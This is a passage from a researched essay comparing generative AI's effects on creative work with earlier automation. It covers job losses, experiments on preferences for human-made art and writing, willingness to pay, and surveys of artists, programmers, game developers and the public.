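Who loses depends partly on how employers pay. Falling cloth prices hit every weaver at once, including the experienced ones, whereas salaried staff in 2026 are mostly keeping their jobs and the losses fall on people trying to start a career. That is easier on families with a mortgage, but it may do damage later, because a firm that stops hiring junior editors and programmers will have nobody to promote to senior jobs. German manufacturers also kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners when they brought in robots, so the pattern seems to depend on how firms treat their staff rather than what the staff make.

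Factory job losses were concentrated in particular places. In the United States, robots went mainly to car plants, and much of the harm fell on Detroit and other towns in the industrial Midwest, where shops and builders lost customers when the plants cut jobs. Handloom weaving was concentrated in Lancashire and around Glasgow. Generative AI's losses are spread across many places but concentrated by age and occupation. A client in Ohio who stops paying for product descriptions may be taking work from a writer in Nairobi or Manila, who isn't counted in American statistics. The French Treasury reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT, which cluster in big cities with plenty of other employers.

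Moving to other work should therefore be easier than it was for a weaver in a village of weavers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a 2026 study by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre that tried to measure how well workers could cope with losing a job, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. Of about 37 million Americans in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, they estimated that some 26 million were better placed than average to cope. About 6 million were badly placed, most of them women in clerical jobs.

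Young graduates have had a harder time than those figures suggest. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, sorts new graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. For the most exposed, employment at the start of their careers has fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they are taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Base pay in the ADP data wouldn't show much of this, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of a software firm never joins the software firm's payroll.

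Manning and Aguirre's estimate also assumes that the other jobs will still exist, but an illustrator who retrains as a programmer moves into an occupation that generative AI has already reached.

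## Whether buyers value human origin more in art than in manufactured goods

Customers could limit these losses by choosing human work even when a machine does the job as well for less money. They might do so for a poem but not for a chair, because a poem may lose something if nobody meant it, while a chair is just as useful whoever made it. Creative and factory work would then differ in kind because of what they produce, not because of the labour itself. Studies of tens of thousands of people suggest that buyers do care more about human origin in art, but that they also care about it in at least one manufactured good, spectacle frames.

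### Tattoos, skulls and glasses

In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni compared things people choose to express something about themselves, which they call symbolic consumption, with things people choose for a practical purpose.

Researchers first asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and to choose between a person and a robot supervised by a professional. The students were told that the results would be identical. In two other experiments, people imagined being a doctor who wanted a poster of a skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. Everyone saw the same two drawings, one credited to a person and the other to an algorithm or a drawing robot, with the credits swapped for half the participants. In the last experiment, people chose between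 human and robot production of either the frame or the lenses for a pair of glasses, at the same price.

The table shows the average lean towards the human option, in points from neutral. The scale had six points for tattoos and glasses and seven for posters.

| Product | Participants | Symbolic use | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo (getting or removing one) | 144 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Skull poster, person or algorithm | 322 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
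| Skull poster, painter or robot | 402 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Glasses (frame or lenses) | 201 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The preference for human-made products was at least twice as strong for symbolic uses as for practical ones, but it remained for practical uses too. The lenses were the only case where it was too small to distinguish from indifference. Spectacle frames are also ordinary manufactured goods, so the distinction that matters here isn't between art and manufacturing.

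Granulo and colleagues think that people want something unique when they are expressing themselves, and that they expect robots to make identical copies. In the painter and robot experiment, the gap between decorating and teaching was clear among people with a strong need to be different and absent among those with a weak one. If sameness is the problem, it should largely not apply to image generators, which can make a new picture for every customer.

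Earlier experiments on handmade goods point to another motive. Shoppers found a product more attractive if they believed it was handmade, largely because they felt the maker had put love into it. They would also pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to show love than when they wanted the gift that worked best. *Made with Love*, from the Australian university QUT, describes a 2025 follow-up in which people imagined buying a mug for someone they loved. Calling the mug handmade raised the price they would pay, but only among people the researchers didn't class as "doers".

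### Originals and duplicates

The best evidence that people distinguish sharply between art and other objects comes from experiments on copies. The psychologist George Newman told students that an object had burned and that someone had made an exact duplicate from the same mould. He told half of them that the object was a tool and the other half that it was a sculpture. According to an article on the National Arts Program website, students overwhelmingly thought that the duplicate tool was the same object and that the duplicate sculpture wasn't.

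Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, ran five experiments on why people value originals. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes one in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. People who believed that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence gave the paintings similar values. Those who believed that one artist had copied the other valued the copy much less and the original more.

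In the other, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of leaving the work to machinery. Handwork made far less difference to how they valued the furniture.

These results come close to the popular intuition about poems and chairs, but human labour alone doesn't explain them. The copied painting was also made by hand, as was the fake Vermeer that Jarrett mentions, a forgery by Han van Meegeren that lost nearly all its value when people learned the truth. Buyers of originals want a particular creative act by a particular person. A picture from an image generator isn't a duplicate of anything, so we can't infer directly from experiments on copies what people would pay for it.

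Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The mind in the object*, came closer to this question because some of their six experiments compared designs by a person with designs by software. They concluded that the maker matters for objects people see as symbolic, but not for objects people value as useful or merely beautiful. On their account, using a machine doesn't lower an object's value as long as each object captures its own moment of the maker's expression. If an artist models one soda can in clay and a machine carves it in marble three times, the sculptures are worth less than if she had modeled three different cans for the machine to carve.

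Their conclusion separates expressive objects from practical ones more sharply than the skull poster results do, because people in that study preferred the human's drawing even for teaching anatomy. But both groups of researchers agree that buyers care most about origin when an object is meant to express something, roughly as philosophers of expression would predict.

### Whether people can tell

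Buyers can favour human work only if they know which work is human. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and asked readers to tell them apart. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who sorted 60.6 per cent of the pictures correctly on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants took 42 per cent of the AI pictures for human work and 37 per cent of the human pictures for AI.

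Respondents also named a favourite, and six of the ten most popular were AI pictures. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else and how often the respondent called pictures human. The link held for all 50 pictures and was just as strong for the AI ones. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or they may reason that a picture that moved them must have been made by a person. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

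Of the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed that a human had made it.

The test has some biases, since the organiser had removed AI pictures with garbled text or malformed hands, and readers of one blog aren't typical of the public. But generators have improved since 2024, so the same test would probably be harder now. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) also reports signs that people prefer AI-made images. People do no better with music. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97 per cent failed to sort three songs correctly into AI-made and human-made.

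### Whether they like it less once they know

Experimenters usually study how knowing who made a work affects people's opinion of it by showing everyone the same work and changing only the name of the maker. The largest such project on writing, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, ratings fell by 6.2 per cent on average when readers believed that AI had written the text, which would lower a story's score from 7 out of 10 to about 6.6.

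The penalty was small, but nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that they switched between poems and prose, replaced human characters with aliens and robots, gave the software a name and a gender, and had people read about its emotional abilities beforehand. Readers were just as harsh when they believed that a person had written the story with AI as a tool. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers thought the writing was less authentic.

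Other label experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels switched. The labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards the version people believed was human. Thirteen AI models given the same task were two and a half times as biased, presumably because they had learned the bias from people.

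Researchers at Stanford and Reed College found that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when music was labelled as AI, regardless of who or what had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. The researchers thought that listeners stopped hearing the music as a composer's attempt to tell them something.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that AI labels slightly reduce how much people like a picture or find it beautiful, and moderately reduce how much meaning they see in it. The results varied widely between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, adds that the bias was stronger among older people, stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries, and nearly absent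 in some settings. De Rooij notes that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which isn't how artists generally use it, so they may exaggerate the reaction.

### Whether they pay less

People give up nothing by rating a work lower on a ten-point scale, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on such preferences. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans and gave them a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had.

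The story stopped halfway, as a professor began to answer a student who had used AI for a writing assignment. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do to get it. The researchers drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much paid it and got the ending, so they had no reason to offer more or less than the ending was worth to them.

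Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. But their average offer was within 0.2 cents of the other readers', at about 18 cents, and their offers of typing time differed by less than 2 per cent. Among the roughly 37 per cent of all readers who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not change the offers.

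This result is striking because the comparison was with an acclaimed author. However, the readers were already halfway through the story and wanted to know what happened, unlike someone choosing a new book in a shop. A few cents is also too little to seriously test anyone's principles, and nobody else could see the choice. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that some people may pay extra for human work partly to be seen doing so.

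Their experiment still casts doubt on what people say they would buy, including the tattoos and the skull posters, where no money changed hands. Granulo and colleagues also told people that the glasses would cost the same either way, so their study measured which kind people prefer when the price is equal. An illustrator who charges $200 needs customers with a much stronger preference than that, because a generated picture costs a few cents.

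### Films and songs on sale

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science fiction film and the first fully AI-made feature to reach Chinese cinemas, opened on 23 October 2026 and failed badly. It cost $1.5 million and had taken about $180,000 by the Monday after its release, according to Ganglani's *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (2026). Chen's *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (2026), which gives a higher budget, reports that by 29 October it had taken $213,000 and was filling 0.2 per cent of seats. The takings did not cover the bill for AI computing, according to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026).

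Complaints about the film were mostly about its story, so its failure doesn't show that audiences won't pay for films no human made. One viewer told Chen that the plot was scattered and that the film had a heavy "AI flavor". These are performance-based objections. Loynds (2026) points out in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* that a $200 animated film had become a hit in China, so audiences weren't paying for expensive production either. Ganglani suggests that Chinese viewers may be happy with AI in microdramas, the very short serials people watch on their phones. A single flop is also weak evidence, because plenty of films with human directors lose money.

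AI music has found listeners. The band the Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025, before its makers admitted that AI had generated the songs. That November, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, around a third of all new uploads. These tracks drew only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties. The low share may not mean that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer leaves such tracks out of its recommendations and most new songs by people also get hardly any plays.

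Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much more buyers pay for work sold as human-made than for equivalent AI-made work. The Authors Guild has offered American writers a "Human Authored" mark for their books since 2025, so it must expect some readers to care, but that isn't evidence that they pay more. The stock-image marketplace in the freelance research suggests the opposite, because customers there bought more pictures once AI ones were on offer. At the top of the art market, buyers have paid a lot for AI work that came with a story. Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 in 2018, and the buyer knew an algorithm had generated it.

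### Degree or kind

Even if a study found a premium for human-made art, that would not show a difference in kind, because manufactured goods can earn a premium for human origin too. Kreuzbauer and colleagues mention Swiss watches. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time than the most expensive mechanical one, yet mechanical watches bring in most of the Swiss industry's export revenue. Buyers are paying partly for gold and status, but much of the advertising promotes the watchmaker's handwork.

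Research on general attitudes to AI also gives little sign that art is a special case. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. In its results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, aversion was 0.18 in entertainment and lifestyle and 0.12 in operations and management, a gap that could easily be chance. It was 0.45 in law and public safety. People also disliked AI hardly more on subjective tasks than on objective ones.

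Physical robots provoked the strongest reaction by far, at 0.83. This is some evidence against the view that people accept machines in the physical world and object only when software takes over creative work, but just 13 of the 440 results concerned robots. The studies also date from 2023 or earlier, and few of them were about art.

One comparison suggests that creative writing is unusual. In the pooled results, people hardly minded AI with limited autonomy (0.05, against 0.28 for AI that acted largely by itself), but Raj, Berg and Seamans found no such tolerance for authors who used AI as a tool. Readers may treat a story as something one person says to another, so any help from a machine counts against it, whereas a claims handler who uses software is still handling the claim.

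Some works depend entirely on their origin. A memoir fails if nobody had the childhood it describes, and a love letter fails if its writer felt nothing. This apparent difference in kind doesn't follow the division between art and manufactured goods. Fans pay a fortune for a factory-made guitar because a star once played it, and an identical guitar from the same production line won't do. Most novels, films and pictures aren't presented as records of their makers' lives or feelings.

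Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* quotes Puntoni, who expects the preference for human labour in symbolic goods to last and says it may grow as machines do more. If he is right, some painters and novelists could become like Swiss watchmakers, selling fewer pieces at high prices to people who care how the pieces were made.

### Work bought for use

Much commercial writing, illustration and code is more like eyeglass lenses, which people buy for their function, than frames, which they also choose to express their taste. There seems to be no study of whether a "human-made" label would make a payroll program more attractive.

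The evidence on whether authorship labels matter for practical text is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The message changed people's views by about the same amount in all three groups.

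In NIM's *Transparency without trust*, people found identical adverts less natural and less useful when they were labelled as AI-made, and were less willing to look into the product or buy it. The effect was weaker for high-tech products and stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Advertisers buy adverts for practical use, so even work bought for use can lose value when its audience learns that AI made it.

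However, the advertiser pays for the copy, and someone else reads it. Most commissioned illustration also has a buyer who is not its audience. A novelist who needs a jacket mainly wants readers to pick up the book, so she has a commercial reason to hire an illustrator only if enough of them would avoid AI jackets and could tell which ones those were. Judging by the blog's test, readers who tried to avoid AI jackets by eye would also reject more than a third of those painted by people.

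## Who objects to generative AI, and to what

Readers offered almost as much money to read the end of a story when they believed AI had written it as when they believed a famous author had. Many people whose work AI can do are far more hostile to AI than those readers. People commonly attribute this hostility to the nature of the work.

Surveys can roughly test that explanation. If it is right, programmers should react much as artists do, since it puts code and art in the same group. The public should also oppose automating art even when AI does it well, and robots and other physical machines should have caused less anger.

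### Artists and programmers

Professional visual artists seem almost unanimous in disliking generative AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 people who had earned money from visual art, including illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI, including 92 per cent who disliked it strongly, and 85 per cent never used it in their work. Four in five thought they were competing with it, and 54 per cent said it had reduced their income.

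These figures probably overstate artists' hostility. The lead researcher, who is also an illustrator, found most of the participants by asking artists in the same social network to pass on an invitation. The researchers checked portfolios to confirm that participants were artists, but they introduced the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with strong complaints. Adobe's survey, in which 86 per cent of creators used generative AI, probably understates hostility, so the true figure for artists probably lies between the two.

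The artists' comments suggest several reasons for refusing to use AI. One had tried the tools and got nothing usable. Another tried early image generators but stopped after learning that their developers had used artists' pictures without permission. Some also had a commercial reason. A scientific illustrator wrote that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using AI, and a comics artist said that many clients came partly because the artist didn't use it.

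Artists who worked for an employer more often felt pressure to use AI. About a third of all participants said that bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers, who expected to save time, while freelancers' clients were the main source of discouragement because they worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One participant's former boss had said that employees who wanted a future at the company needed to embrace AI.

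Programmers use AI far more. In annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). A smaller survey in April 2026 covered AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of respondents used agents at work every day, compared with 14 per cent in the 2025 survey.

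Stack Overflow's latest annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), was published in October 2026 and draws on 30,903 responses from 169 countries. A third of those who answered a question about job satisfaction were unhappy at work, and 22 per cent were happy. Stack Overflow connects this with the pace of innovation and an uncertain market, but job satisfaction can fall for many other reasons. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the 2026 figure for AI use is not directly comparable with earlier ones because Stack Overflow reworded the question and stopped asking people whether they were professional developers. The respondents are also volunteers, who mostly hear about the survey through Stack Overflow's site.

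Programmers use AI tools heavily, but their opinion of them has worsened. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share with a favourable view fell from 70 to 60 per cent between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Still, 64 per cent of developers in 2025 did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. Their most common complaint seems to be that AI makes mistakes, an objection to its performance. The artists also complained of mistakes, as well as theft and lost commissions.

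Stack Overflow and Jiang and colleagues asked different questions, so a study that asked many trades the same question is more useful. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 American workers rated tasks from their own jobs in early 2025. After considering whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, they said how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent of those in arts, design and media.

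One worker in that sector wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "No content creation", which is close to what Joanna Maciejewska asked for. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly thought human involvement was essential. Across all trades, people were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, or tasks whose automation might put them out of work, but both relationships were weak. This is the best evidence that creative workers feel differently about automation from other people who work at a computer, but it doesn't support grouping programmers with them.

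### Programmers who make games

Games studios employ artists, writers and programmers on the same product, so they offer a closer comparison. *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,300 people by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, an annual industry event. Fifty-two per cent thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, and 7 per cent thought its impact was positive. The negative share was 64 per cent among visual and technical artists, 63 per cent among designers and writers, and 59 per cent among programmers.

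Fewer than 400 artists and fewer than 400 programmers took part, so a five-point gap between them could easily be chance. Game programmers seem to react much as game artists do.

This result creates a problem for the popular argument, though it looks like support. Writing code for a game is much the same kind of work as writing code for a bank, so if the kind of work explained the reaction, games programmers should agree with other programmers. Yet most developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey viewed AI tools favourably. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since GDC asked about the effect on an industry and Stack Overflow asked about tools for the respondent's own job. A games programmer could welcome a coding assistant and still think that generated pictures are ruining games, but would then be objecting on behalf of colleagues and players, not because AI had taken over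 coding.

GDC's figures also show the share of respondents with a negative view of generative AI rising from 18 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026. The organisers publish this comparison but warn against relying on it, because they changed the questions and the mix of respondents in 2026. They say reliable year-on-year data will not be available until 2027. The changes included a greater effort to reach investors and marketers. Business staff use AI more than most of the industry and like it more, so including more of them should have lowered the negative share. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, though it is unclear how much.

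Games workers have had other reasons to be gloomy. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents had lost a job in the past two years, and 48 per cent of those had not found another. Only 6 per cent of the people affected said their company had given automation or AI as a reason, far fewer than mentioned restructuring, budget cuts or cancelled projects. Someone who has just been through layoffs may still fear a technology that could let studios manage with fewer people.

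Opinions also vary with rank. Among upper managers, 47 per cent used generative AI, compared with 29 per cent of the people below them, and executives were more likely than most to think it was good for the industry. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote: "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Other respondents kept quiet about using it. A designer in California told nobody, for fear of backlash, and a marketing manager in Canada admitted to being outspoken against AI while trying out ideas on ChatGPT.

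Many of those who do use AI keep it out of the game itself. Of the 36 per cent who used it at work, 81 per cent used it for research or brainstorming, 19 per cent to generate art or other material for games, and 5 per cent for features that players would see. An audio director in New York said that nothing AI-generated reaches players. The distinction here is between what players see and the work behind it. This differs from the distinction between repetitive and varied tasks, because brainstorming is highly varied work.

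### Why programmers use it more

One likely reason is that programmers usually operate the software themselves. A programmer asks for code, checks it, and delivers the program to an employer who still needs someone to do this work. A café owner who uses an image generator may not need an illustrator. The programmers' advantage may not last. People who can't program now use AI agents to build simple applications, and employment among young programmers has already fallen, so the 64 per cent who saw no threat in 2025 may have been too optimistic.

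Pay probably matters as well, because most programmers have a salary to protect them from falling prices and many illustrators don't. But staff at games companies are also salaried, and they are still hostile to AI. Employers can also require salaried staff to use AI. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 50 per cent of senior executives and 52 per cent of software architects, who plan how large systems fit together, used AI agents daily, compared with 40 per cent of developers. Stack Overflow thinks executives' support is helping to decide which tools companies adopt, so some programmers may use AI because their managers want them to.

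Another possible reason is that programmers are used to sharing. Many publish their code as open source, which others can copy and change, so a model that learns from the code may seem to them much like a stranger reading it. No survey seems to test this. This explanation is also easy to exaggerate, since open-source licences set conditions, and some programmers sued over an assistant that allegedly ignored them. Artists share too, as fan artists do with the templates they draw for others.

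The most convincing explanation is that people value most programs, such as a payroll system, for what they do and not for who wrote them. This also fits the games survey. A game is partly an expressive work, and players may reject one that no person seems to have made, so a games programmer has a reason to worry about AI that a payroll programmer doesn't. On this account, the kind of product explains more than the kind of task, so the popular argument is right that art differs from a practical good but wrong that repetition makes the difference.

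### What the public would allow

The public's objections are a separate matter from those of workers, who have an interest in their own jobs. The distinction between performance-based and principle-based objections comes from *Performance or Principle* (2025), a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person judged ten occupations chosen at random, first with AI as it was at the time and then imagining AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the share of occupations that most people would let AI take over rose from 30 per cent in the first case to 58 per cent in the second.

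Friis and Riley wrote seven statements about whether using AI in a job is wrong in itself, to find objections that would remain even if AI performed better. One says that the job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI becomes. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and an occupation counted as morally off-limits if its average was clearly above the midpoint of 4, according to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026). About 12 per cent of occupations met this threshold, including clergy (5.91) and childcare workers (5.86).

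Artists belong to this group too, along with athletes and funeral directors, according to HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). At the other extreme, people would accept automating the jobs of cashiers and conveyor operators even before AI can do them. This supports the popular argument, because many Americans think it would be wrong to replace artists, not only that AI would do the job badly, and they don't have this moral objection to replacing conveyor operators.

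Most of the jobs people want to protect from automation aren't creative. Many involve care, emotional work, public speaking or spiritual leadership. People also hesitated to automate the work of bakers and nuclear reactor operators, even with better AI, although factories have baked bread for a long time. The public seems to protect work that involves a relationship, and this may include art because people see it as one person addressing another.

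Harvard Business School's accounts of the study don't show where writers or programmers rank. The closest occupation they cover is probably search marketing, which involves a lot of commercial writing and coming up with ideas for content. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI* reports that search marketing strategists scored 2.31, and that of the ten occupations charted, only file clerks scored lower. Sympathy for artists may therefore not extend to commercial writers. The word "artist" may also make people think of a painter in a studio rather than someone laying out a leaflet.

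The study is better at showing the overall pattern than at ranking particular jobs. Its 23,570 ratings cover 940 occupations, or about 25 each, which is enough to show that clergy stand out but not to separate, say, illustrators from graphic designers. Riley also points out that people may feel less comfortable once automation stops being hypothetical, and the survey didn't ask them about their own jobs.

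Other research suggests that the people who object most are harder to persuade. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants didn't oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would go on opposing AI even if it proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's result, because the large rise in support may have come from people who had doubts but no fixed objection. Some opponents may also be more open to persuasion than they think, since it is easy to tell a researcher that nothing would change your mind.

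The same research found that people's attitudes to all four uses were correlated, as if each person had a single general tendency to see AI as a moral matter. If the backlash arose because creative work is special, we would expect many people to oppose AI in the arts but not mind it elsewhere.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 American adults judge a selection from 100 uses of AI, including a romantic relationship with a robot and letting AI decide criminal sentences. Five judgments predicted very accurately which uses people would accept: whether a use was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural, or made it harder to hold anyone accountable. Whether the work was creative or repetitive was not one of the five. Someone might still object to AI poetry because it seems dishonest or unnatural, but those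 complaints could apply just as well to a chatbot that pretends to be a friend.

### Whether robots caused less anger

Americans worried about automation before generative AI existed. For *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine a future in which robots and computers did many of the jobs people do now. Seventy-two per cent were worried and 33 per cent were enthusiastic. Eighty-five per cent favoured limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Fifty-eight per cent wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

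That last answer seems to contradict Friis and Riley, whose participants would let AI take over most occupations if it were better and cheaper. The two surveys may have measured different things, because people asked about automation in general tend to think of mass unemployment, while those asked about file clerks tend to think of the work itself. Either way, the Pew survey shows that people disliked the idea of machines taking jobs long before AI could generate images.

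Robots also affected how people voted. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in thirteen western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because robots may already have pushed some people into other work, the researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots. A man with little schooling from an industrial region would count as exposed even if he now drove a van. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after they controlled for attitudes to immigration and traditional values.

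Frey, Berger and Chen found something similar in the United States, where districts with more robots swung towards Donald Trump in 2016. These votes were a reaction to the effects of robots, but most weren't a backlash against the technology itself. Radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, and voters may not know that robots contributed to their falling pay.

In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association, the American dockworkers' union, went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. They wanted higher pay and a ban on automated cranes, gates and container trucks. Talks had broken down that June over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that let lorries through without a union member. A much better pay offer ended the strike, but the dispute over automation continued until January. Crane driving isn't usually considered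 creative, but the dockworkers were at least as determined to resist automation as most illustrators, and much better organised.

Perhaps creative workers have more to lose because they love what they do. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tested the general idea with a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers valued purpose, learning or contributing to society most in their jobs, 23 per cent the company of colleagues, 17 per cent status, and 26 per cent pay and benefits. The first group made up 38 per cent of professionals, 34 per cent of managers and 33 per cent of people in craft and related trades.

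Jacobs also asked people what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising to 120 per cent. Twenty-one per cent of office workers and 17 per cent of manual and service workers refused every offer. Most people in both groups would quit for their full salary or less. Still, manual workers seem to lose nearly as much as office workers when a machine takes a job they value.

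Nearly a third of the classified workers gave equal weight to two or three motives, and Jacobs settled these ties by choosing the rarer motive, which was usually not money. This rule probably makes people look less interested in pay than they are, although Jacobs got consistent results without it. It shouldn't much affect the comparison between office and manual workers. The survey also doesn't report on artists separately, and its manual group includes shop and care workers as well as factory workers.

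Jacobs found a larger difference in who feels threatened. Forty per cent of office workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. A simpler explanation of why office workers are complaining now is that people object to the machines that threaten their own jobs, which for welders and machinists were robots.

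Car buyers never boycotted cars that robots had welded, but players do threaten to boycott games with AI art. Welders also didn't generally shame colleagues who used robots. The two backlashes are therefore only partly alike. Automating physical work caused plenty of anger, which people mostly expressed through strikes and elections. The backlash against automating creative work also involves customers, and artists who punish each other for using the tools.

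### What people object to

Today's complaints about generative AI fall roughly into five kinds: livelihood, consent, quality, authenticity, and the power of the AI companies, including the data centres they build. Most people who object have more than one complaint. In GDC's survey, more than 1,600 people explained how they decided whether to use AI, and about 30 per cent of the answers opposed any use. The main concerns were where the training data came from, how much energy AI consumes, and the loss of jobs.

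Concern about livelihood is common well beyond the arts. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June survey of 1,005 American workers in which half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason. In a separate survey, from which the article takes its title, 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and 30 per cent of those did so mainly out of fear for their jobs.

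The second survey counts refusing to use the company's tools and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad as sabotage, but it also counts putting company information into public AI tools and using AI systems that the company hasn't approved. People who do the last two may like AI better than their employer does. Both surveys also come from companies with something to sell, since one helps firms choose software and the other was partly the work of Writer, which sells AI to businesses.

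The fear has some basis. Lichtenberg reports that research by the investment firm Apollo found real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points slower in occupations that use AI heavily than in others, with no clear effect on employment. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any change in base pay, so economists haven't settled the matter. Illustrators, clerks and dockworkers can all share this complaint, so it isn't specific to creative work.

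Owners of code and legal summaries have also complained that companies trained models on their work without consent, so the complaint doesn't depend on the work being creative. It wouldn't apply to most factory machines, though, because they didn't need thousands of finished products from the workers they replaced.

Workers in general worry most often about quality. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 28 per cent of participants expressed fear or another negative feeling when talking about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23 per cent feared losing their job, and 16 per cent felt that it lacked something human. Friis and Riley's participants behaved as if their doubts about quality would fade as AI improved. But games workers have become more hostile over two years in which the models improved greatly, which suggests that quality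 isn't their main concern.

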